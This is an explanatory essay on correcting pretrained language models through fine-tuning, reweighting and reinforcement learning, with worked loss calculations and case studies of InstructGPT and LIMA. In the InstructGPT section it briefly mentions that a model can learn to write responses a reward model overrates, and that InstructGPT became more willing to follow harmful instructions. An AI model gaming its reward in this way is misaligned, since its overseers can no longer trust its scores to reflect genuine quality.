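# Fine-tuning and reweighting as corrections to pretraining data

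## Pretraining and two ways of correcting it

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, a long phase of training on a corpus of text that people wrote for other people to read, not to train a model. The corpus is usually trillions of words and word-parts long. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds that nobody wants from an assistant. Developers can correct it through fine-tuning or reweighting, neither of which changes the text of the corpus. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a much smaller set of new examples. In instruction tuning, the most common form, each example pairs an instruction with a good response. In reweighting, they keep their existing examples but make some count more than others in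 training.

### Tokens, loss and the gradient step

A model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are one token each, but words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The probabilities a model gives to tokens depend on its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters.

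Suppose that a document in the corpus begins "So long and thanks for all" and the model has reached the word "for". In an example from the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, which cuts the vocabulary to four words for simplicity, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Here that token is "all", and the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. Had the document gone on with "that", the loss would have been 2.53. For a whole document of T tokens, training uses the average:

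ℓ(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together and xₜ for the token at position t. Nobody has to label anything, because the document itself supplies the right answer at every position.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient, ∇ℓ(θ), is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. A gradient step moves every parameter a small distance the other way:

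θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores, and the loss pushes the true token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. It pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. In the example, "all" gets a push of 0.56, while "the", "your" and "that" get −0.33, −0.15 and −0.08. If the model had already given "all" a probability of 0.99, the upward push would have been 0.01. A model therefore learns little from text it already predicts well.

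The same rule applies whatever the text contains. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "The square root of 4 is", where the next word is "2", and "The professor said that", where it is "he". Training on sentences like the first teaches a model arithmetic, while training on many like the second teaches it that professors are men. A web corpus is full of both. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most open corpora start, holds about 100 trillion tokens, gathered indiscriminately. Held, a former member of Meta's pretraining data team, calls most of it "garbage (or worse)" in the lecture *Data, Data, and Data*. Filters remove much of that, but *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code among the things a model learns to imitate.

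Useful and unwanted behaviour can come from the same documents. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25%. The more 4chan text they added, the more toxic the base model's writing became, and the better the model got at recognising toxic text. Moderate amounts also raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activations, models pretrained with some 4chan text ended up less toxic than models pretrained without it. The models were small and the toxic text came from a single forum, so the best proportion probably does not carry over to larger models. But the experiment shows why a developer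 cannot assume that removing bad documents will remove only bad behaviour.

### Training as a weighted sum

Number the examples in the corpus from 1 to N and write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i. Training then tries to make this sum small:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

The number wᵢ is the weight of example i. In plain pretraining all the weights are equal. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, wᵢ only scales example i's contribution to the gradient.

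Each way of correcting a model is an operation on this sum. Reweighting changes wᵢ, and deleting an example sets wᵢ to 0. Fine-tuning adds a few new terms at the end of training. Rewriting an example changes ℓᵢ, because the model now has to predict different words. Before language models existed, machine-learning researchers used reweighting to reduce the influence of mislabelled examples in classifiers. *DataFlex* (2026) cites a formal result that choosing a subset of the data is reweighting with weights of 0 and 1, and that mixing sources in chosen proportions is reweighting with one weight per source. According to a survey by Wu (2026), *Data Optimization for LLMs*, developers weight whole domains (groups of documents with a common source or subject) in pretraining, and weight single examples or pairs of responses only later, when the datasets are small enough.

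Deletion is the bluntest of these operations, and Wu notes that deleting a document that looks worthless may remove a rare signal the model needs for unusual inputs. A developer can use a weight of zero without deleting anything by applying it to tokens instead of documents. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025), researchers included toxic Reddit posts in the training data and switched off the loss on the toxic tokens, but left those tokens in the text. The model was therefore not trained to produce the toxic tokens, but it still used them as context for predicting what came after.

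A small calculation gives a feel for the size of these effects. Take 10,000 examples and give 100 of them, 1%, ten times the weight of the others. The 100 now contribute 100 × 10 = 1,000 units of weight and the other 9,900 contribute 9,900, so the favoured examples hold 1,000 / 10,900, or about 9.2%, of the total. In general, a fraction f with weight k has the share

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

and to bring 1% of the examples up to half of the total, k would have to be 99. The share of the weight is also not the share of the change in the model. If the model already predicts the 100 examples well, their gradients are close to zero, and ten times almost nothing is still almost nothing.

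A developer could instead show the model the favoured examples ten times as often. The expected gradient at any one step would be the same, but more samples would give a steadier estimate of it, and under a fixed budget they would crowd out other examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, separated the effect of weight from that of frequency. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, and changed only the weights. With equal weights, the model scored 31.40 on MMLU and 27.67 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. When they gave mathematics twice the weight of knowledge, which by the formula raises its share from 12.5% to about 22%, the scores rose to 32.27 and 38.59 with no additional mathematics in the training data. Higher weights continued to improve mathematics for a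 while but eventually weakened the model's general knowledge.

The gain in mathematics is large, but the gain on MMLU is less convincing, because guessing alone scores about 25 on a four-option test and each figure comes from a single training run. The same researchers also built a rule that automatically weights each domain in inverse proportion to the square root of its current loss, and found an average gain of 7.84 points across five tests in a longer run that included code.

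### Why order matters

The weighted sum is the same whatever order its terms are added in. The order of the training examples would matter much less if developers trained a model to the exact minimum of this sum, but they do not. A pretraining run typically passes over most of its text only once or a few times, and each step uses the gradient at the current parameters. An early example therefore changes a model that is still close to random, while a late one changes a model that is already formed and has no later examples after it to undo its effect.

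Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the order of training data can matter. In two further runs, they used the same 26.25 billion tokens of knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics, but presented them one after the other. The model finished at 36.62 on GSM8K when mathematics came last, but at 0.76 when mathematics came first, after losing nearly 18 points during the knowledge stage. Knowledge fell much less when mathematics came last, by under two points on MMLU, though the knowledge scores had little room to fall.

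Training order also leaves a trace inside the model that is hard to remove. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn and found that the model's internal activations for the datasets lined up in the order of training. The researchers could still tell the datasets apart after 30 more passes on mixed data, even though this training gave the model no reason to keep them separate.

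During fine-tuning, the corpus's terms usually drop out of the sum. The "few new terms at the end" then supply the whole gradient, and the corpus acts only through the parameters it has already shaped. This helps explain how a small dataset can change a model's manner so visibly. It also means that fine-tuning does not revisit the documents from which the model learned an unwanted habit.

### The stages of a current pipeline

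Developers now correct a model several times over. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the process as nested functions, in which each stage takes the model left by the one before and the innermost model has random parameters. The usual order is this:

| Stage | Data | What a training step does |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books, papers, code | Raises the probability of the next token |
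| Midtraining | A smaller, selected mix rich in mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning | The same |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instructions with good responses | The same, but only for the tokens of the response |
| Preference training | Two responses to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected | Raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts for which a program or another model can score the answer | Raises the probability of the model's own better-scoring answers and lowers that of the worse ones |

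Training after midtraining is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is instruction tuning with the loss on the response only, so the instruction's tokens have a weight of zero and serve as context. Reinforcement learning is closer to the weighted sum than it may seem. In the version that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, a program checks them, and each answer is weighted by how far its score is above or below the group's. The training examples are thus the model's own answers, and their weights can be negative.

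Midtraining is the most recent of the five to be named as a separate stage. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an intermediate stage in which developers improve data quality, adapt the learning rate and lengthen the texts that the model can handle. It makes base models harder to distinguish from corrected ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline whose datasets and intermediate models are all published. Its developers deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, so the base model had already trained on instructions before instruction tuning began.

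The later stages of training change fastest. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how they went from three steps in 2022 (supervised fine-tuning, training a model of human preferences, and reinforcement learning against that model) to 2026 recipes in which developers train many specialist models and merge them into one.

Fine-tuning can also leave the original parameters unchanged. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes the pretrained parameters, adds pairs of small matrices to the network's layers, and trains only these. The product of each pair acts as a correction to one of the large pretrained matrices. *LoRA* (2021) reports that this cuts the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

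### What an example trains

A fine-tuning dataset might include a response to the prompt "What is 27 plus 15?" that opens with a friendly phrase, works through the units and tens on numbered lines, and ends with 42 in bold type. Only a handful of the response's tokens depend on the addition. A gradient step on it makes correct carrying more likely, but also friendly openings, numbered lines and bold type. If the developer gives the example ten times the weight, the push toward each of these behaviors grows tenfold.

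The developer may have wanted only the addition. The training procedure has no explicit representation of the capability, meaning a label, description or measurement that identifies which capability an example trains. A capability here is something a model can do across many inputs, such as adding numbers or translating, whether or not it does so by default. The weighted sum contains only texts and numbers, with no place for such a label.

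Some methods label data, but mostly by topic rather than by capability. Li, Zhang and colleagues use domains based on subject, and *ToReMi* (2025) adjusts the weights of pretraining documents by topic. A topic label doesn't identify a capability, because "mathematics" covers a proof, a biography of the person who found it and a forum argument about it, and training on each teaches something different. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) links types of data to the capabilities they should improve, but its controlled test covers only instruction data. Whether such labels would help in filtering or reweighting a pretraining corpus remains an open question.

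In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on school mathematics problems whose correct answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and carried them over to prompts unrelated to mathematics. The researchers then repeated the training with the line "You always speak in Spanish." in front of every example, and tested the model without that line. This time it answered in English, still often in capitals. A line about capitals had the opposite effect. The answers and their weights were the same throughout, so the difference in what the model learned came from the added line. Tan and colleagues suggest that the line already makes Spanish likely during training, which leaves little pressure to change the model's behavior in general. That fits the arithmetic of the gradient step, which shrinks as p approaches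 1.

The selectivity may be fragile. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) tested the same pair of habits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model on which Tan and colleagues had reported a selective effect, but used different training prompts. Every sentence about style in the prompt suppressed both Spanish and capitals, while an irrelevant fact suppressed neither. Evidently, a sentence in the prompt can serve as a description of what an example trains, though not yet a precise one.

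Developers can also be wrong about what their examples teach. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on 17,000 long worked solutions, mainly to improve its mathematics and programming. When the researchers trained on solutions with wrong final answers, accuracy was only 3.2% lower than with correct ones. Most of the benefit came from the structure of the reasoning, though nothing in the data labeled that structure as what the model should learn.

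The following cases, from 2022 to 2026, test this under very different conditions. In each, developers or researchers chose examples, weights or both to change some capability or behaviour, but nothing in the training procedure identified the change they intended. The question is how closely the actual change in the model matched it.

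## InstructGPT: correcting GPT-3 with tens of thousands of examples

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote fluent text but often failed to do what users asked. When researchers asked its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments. This was a reasonable continuation, since writing assignments on the web often appear in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI corrected this problem. The company called the corrected models InstructGPT, and in January 2022 it made models of this kind the default for its customers.

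### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, whom it called labellers. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 12,725 prompts with responses that the labellers had written. The responses were short, averaging 38 tokens when a labeller had also written the prompt and 88 when the prompt came from a customer.

In the second stage, labellers ranked between four and nine model responses to each of 33,207 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). If the labeller preferred response a to response b, the loss is

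−ln σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A one-point lead in reward therefore means a 73% chance that a labeller prefers that response. The reward model correctly predicted the labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on 31,144 customer prompts, for which nobody wrote or ranked anything. The reward model scored 256,000 of the model's responses, or about eight per prompt. From each reward the researchers subtracted a penalty for leaving the starting model:

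β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability the supervised model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02. They added the penalty because a model can otherwise learn to write responses that the reward model overrates.

The next table compares the stages for the largest model. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. The figure for the reward model is an upper bound, calculated from its size and the limit of about 2,000 tokens for a prompt and response together.

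| Stage | Prompts | What people supplied | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | none | nothing made for the purpose | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | one response each | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reward model | 33,207 | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses each | under 0.3 | under 0.01% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | nothing | 60 | 1.65% |

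The whole correction took about 1.8% of the compute used for pretraining. GPT-3's pretraining covered about 300 billion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The labellers' demonstrations came to roughly 0.55 million tokens, or only about two for every million in pretraining.

### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of instructions and good responses, so prompting closed part of the gap without further training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the procedure "unlocks" what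 GPT-3 could already do. The next case, LIMA, tests this interpretation.

Most of the judges were people whose preferences had shaped the models, but labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. The result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The small model was not necessarily more capable, however. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a paragraph, it scored 55% and the large GPT-3 scored 78%.

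The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the large GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which phrase academic language tasks as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Even the model trained only on the 12,725 demonstrations did slightly better than both. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

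The training also had effects that nobody had written examples for. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although about 96% of its fine-tuning data was English. It also became better at following harmful instructions. When the researchers told the models to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT's outputs averaged 0.40 on an automatic toxicity score, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3's. InstructGPT also hedged, for example by answering that nobody can accurately predict what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

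Labellers recorded some of the distinctions that would have helped, marking on a form whether a response made up facts, ignored a constraint or gave harmful advice. But the reward model's loss uses only the ranking of the responses, so training doesn't distinguish a response preferred for its accuracy from one preferred for its caution.

### The last stage as a reweighting

For a single prompt, the third stage looks for the probabilities π that maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

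Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Now define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the first expression turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π*, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the best π is π*. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

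It is also a reweighting. If a developer drew a vast number of responses from the starting model, gave each the weight exp(r/β), and minimised the weighted sum of losses from the first section, the result would again be π*.

Take the request for a frog story, and suppose that the starting model has only three possible responses:

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | Probability × weight | New probability at β = 1 | New probability at β = 0.5 |
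|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More story assignments | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| A dull story | 0.25 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.680 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| A good story | 0.05 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.369 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

At β = 1, the products add up to Z = 1.749, and dividing each by Z gives the new probabilities. The good story gains the most, but the assignments remain the most likely response because they started with a much higher probability. Halving β squares every weight and makes the good story the most likely. With no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the single best response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite earlier work in which models trained for reward alone became repetitive and less fluent.

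### Responses that start at zero

If there were a fourth response, a brilliant story with a reward of 10 and a starting probability of zero, its weight at β = 1 would be about 22,000. Its probability would still be zero, whatever the reward, because the weight multiplies the starting probability. If it had started at one in a million, it would have ended at about 1.2%.

This limit is exact in the formula but excludes almost nothing in a real model, because a language model converts scores into probabilities in a way that gives every token a probability above zero. The practical limit comes from sampling, since reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model writes, and a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in 256,000 samples.

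Even so, such a response can become common. A model that takes the right step half the time completes a 100-step solution with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time. The model can improve this much without ever writing the full solution during training, because it can learn each step from other responses in which that step led to a reward.

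Recent evidence fits this account. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter base model on mathematics. Its average accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, an American school competition, rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, substituting the trained model's most likely token only where the two models' most likely tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain, so the base model could write nearly all of a good solution but went wrong at a few decisions. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the base model's own probabilities, which favours the tokens it already rates as likely, brought no consistent gain on AIME. The reward must therefore have supplied information that those probabilities lacked. The training also narrowed the model. With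 256 attempts per problem, the trained model alone solved 61.4% of the problems, compared with 67.5% for the mixture of the two models.

The formula does not reliably predict how far a real model moves. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a lead of one point in reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. At the true optimum, the highest-scoring responses would therefore have nearly all the probability. InstructGPT did not reach that optimum, presumably because training stopped long before. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early. Korbak and colleagues say their account does not explain some regularities, such as why reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence during training.

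### What GPT-3 lost

The correction made GPT-3 worse at several older tests, a cost that OpenAI calls an "alignment tax". These are scores for the largest model, with a few solved examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning | The same, with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
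| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Some of the loss may reflect a change of style, since SQuADv2 and DROP measure overlap with a short reference answer. But the loss is large, and the scores did not fully recover even when Ouyang and colleagues strengthened the penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising β a hundredfold, to 2. The reward also fell sharply. The recovery was probably incomplete because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, so it does not measure how the model changes on other kinds of text.

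Mixing GPT-3's pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage worked. At each step, the researchers computed the gradient from a batch of this text, multiplied it by 27.8, and added it to the gradient from reinforcement learning. They used eight pretraining examples for every response the model wrote, which doubled the training time. The models that the paper calls InstructGPT include this step, so most of the examples in their final stage came from the pretraining corpus.

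Mixing in pretraining text preserved reading comprehension, but it also brought back some popular errors that reinforcement learning had removed, because the weight applied to the whole corpus. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers to 19% of the questions. Reinforcement learning raised this to 52%, but only to 29% when pretraining text was mixed in. The largest model lost much less, falling from 75% to 69%.

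Developers still mix old data into new stages of training. When Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 to handle longer texts, a trial mix of 66% long documents and 34% shorter ones lowered its scores on a set of earlier tests by 2.5 points. With 34% long documents and 66% shorter ones, the scores fell by 0.8 points.

### Why the corrections are small

A labeller who wrote 1,000 tokens an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 150,000 years to write as much text as GPT-3 was pretrained on. Even for the rankings, OpenAI usually paid only one labeller per comparison to save money. Compute was the other large expense, and repeating the pretraining on an improved corpus would have used about 56 times as much of it as the correction did.

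More examples of the same kind would also have helped little, because a pretrained model learns from them quickly. The supervised model's loss on unseen demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, although labellers' ratings kept rising with more passes. In the experiment with FLAN, the reward levelled off after about 400,000 examples. In reinforcement learning, the small model gained nothing from training on more than 256,000 responses. When the researchers doubled that number, the model had more time to forget what it had learned in pretraining, and its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 slipped below GPT-3's, even with pretraining text mixed in.

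In principle, OpenAI could have searched the corpus for documents that teach a model to follow instructions and given them more weight, but nothing in its 300 billion tokens marked which documents those were. Even for its own prompts, the company had labels only for the type of request, such as brainstorming or summarisation. Writing new examples avoids this sorting because a person decides what each one is for, although the training loss doesn't include that decision.

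### Data and compute since 2022

The amounts have grown, but fine-tuning data is still a small part of what a model reads. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues give the tokens for each stage of the base model, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total for post-training across the Olmo 3 family:

| Stage | Tokens | Share of the total |
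|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 96.8% |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | 1.6% |
| Training on long texts | 50 billion | 0.8% |
| Post-training | 45 billion | 0.7% |

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows Olmo 3's recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference training. The fine-tuning set is about 165 times as large as InstructGPT's set of demonstrations. Human labour limits the size of these datasets less than it did in 2022 because models now write many of the examples, including the long worked reasoning in some of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.

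Compute has grown separately from data. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 43,000 GPU-days (one processor running for one day) to pretrain, midtrain and extend to long texts. After releasing a first reasoning version, its developers continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 processors, using the same prompts and no new data. This added 4,700 GPU-days, or 11% of the base model's total. The score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the score on the 2025 AIME rose from 72.5 to 78.1. A measure of general chat quality fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

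At the largest companies the balance has shifted much further. In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. In a later SemiAnalysis estimate, which Lambert presented in November 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. These shares are of all the companies' compute, including experiments, so they are not comparable with InstructGPT's 1.8%. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that final training runs took only a small part of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers.

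Reinforcement learning needs so much compute because the model has to generate its own training examples, and for many tasks other models have to grade them. Lambert cites Microsoft AI figures in which one attempt at a software engineering problem typically takes 93 minutes and 249 turns. Developers can do all this training without changing the pretraining corpus. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone.

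## LIMA: whether a thousand examples add capabilities or bring them out

OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta (2023) tested that idea in *LIMA* by making the correction very small. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with no human rankings or reinforcement learning. The examples came to about 750,000 tokens, or roughly one for every two million tokens of LLaMA's pretraining.

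### A thousand examples

The researchers took 750 of the examples from websites where people write careful answers or stories: 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an academic collection of language tasks. The prompts ranged widely, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

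Human judges then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of five other models:

| Compared with | LIMA preferred | Tie | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Google's Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The first row is the most informative because Alpaca 65B started from the same LLaMA model as LIMA but was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples that another language model had written. The companies' models started from different base models, so those comparisons involve much more than fine-tuning.

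In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve the responses, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality, however, raised the average grade from 3.33 to 3.83 out of 6. The researchers also tested LIMA in conversations of several turns, for which it had no training examples. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent responses from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues can hardly have taught a model to hold a conversation, so LIMA must already have had most of that ability.

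Zhou and colleagues drew the superficial alignment hypothesis from these results. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that "alignment", their word for the later training, teaches it which of its many formats to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough. But the success of a small set is weaker evidence that the hypothesis is right. Someone who prefers a clear, well-organised answer is partly rewarding its format, which the hypothesis expects fine-tuning to change. The comparisons with other models did not measure whether LIMA had become better at, say, mathematics.

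### What a prompt can replace

If fine-tuning mainly selects a format, a prompt should have much of the same effect. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2024). They first looked at which tokens fine-tuning changes. They had a fine-tuned model answer a question. Then, at every position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the fine-tuned model's next token.

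The base version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 ranked the chat version's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Most of the chat version's tokens that ranked lower were stylistic, such as opening phrases, transitions and safety disclaimers, and they became rarer as the answer went on.

The researchers then wrote URIAL, a fixed prompt with general instructions and three example answers. It changes no parameters. With strong base models, URIAL matched or beat the companies' own fine-tuned versions on the researchers' set of 1,000 instructions, as judged by GPT models. But in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that URIAL still fell short of instruction tuning on MT-Bench, an established test that includes follow-up questions, especially with more capable base models.

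The token counts also understate the change. At each position, the base model was given the chat model's preceding words, so it only had to continue an answer that was already well started. And 7.8% of a 200-token answer is still about 16 tokens. If one of them determines which method is used on a problem, the rest of the answer may follow from it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment on AIME problems.

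### Measuring a correction in bits

LIMA's evidence is a small number of examples, URIAL's is a short prompt, and other researchers have pointed to how few parameters LoRA needs to train. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues compare all three by the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task.

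A task T, in their definition, consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring an output. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

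C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program P has to contain everything it needs, including whatever it requires to understand English. If it can also use a pretrained model with parameters θ, the definition becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

where P_θ is the program with access to the model, whose own size does not count. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that there are many useful tasks for which C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small.

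No procedure can calculate either quantity in general, because nobody can rule out that a shorter program exists. But any working program gives an upper bound on the complexity. The researchers built such programs in three ways:

| What the program stores | What it does | What its length mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | Puts the prompt before each question and leaves the model unchanged | The compressed text of the prompt |
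| Training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers | The compressed text of the examples |
| Trained parameters | Adds LoRA matrices to the model, or replaces its parameters altogether | Usually 16 bits per parameter |

They compressed text using the model's own predictions, so that a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. In the first section's example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, so storing that word would take about 1.2 bits. Without a prediction, storing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 would take about 17 bits. An example that the model already predicts well therefore takes almost no space.

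Parameters take many more bits. The smallest LoRA correction to a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters, or 131,072 bits. Prompts therefore produced most of the best short programs, stored examples the best medium-length ones, and stored parameters the best long ones.

The researchers also tried a form of reweighting. They stored a few examples together with weights that set how strongly each batch changed each layer of the model. They made many attempts, but found no better trade-off between length and score than the other methods gave.

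### How short the programs were

They tested three open base models on school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which uses instructions that can be checked automatically, such as writing only in lower case. With a minimal prompt, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, a program of 3,992 bits raised the translation's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

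Even these small numbers overstate the information about the task, because they include the Python script that loads and runs the model. For a program with a prompt, that script takes about 3,700 bits. If the 4,358-bit program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, only about 650 bits were left for the prompt. That seems too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the prompt more likely specified what kind of answer to give.

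The next 6 points required a program 275 times as long. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of 1.2 million bits, about the size of a small photograph, and even longer programs brought no substantial improvement.

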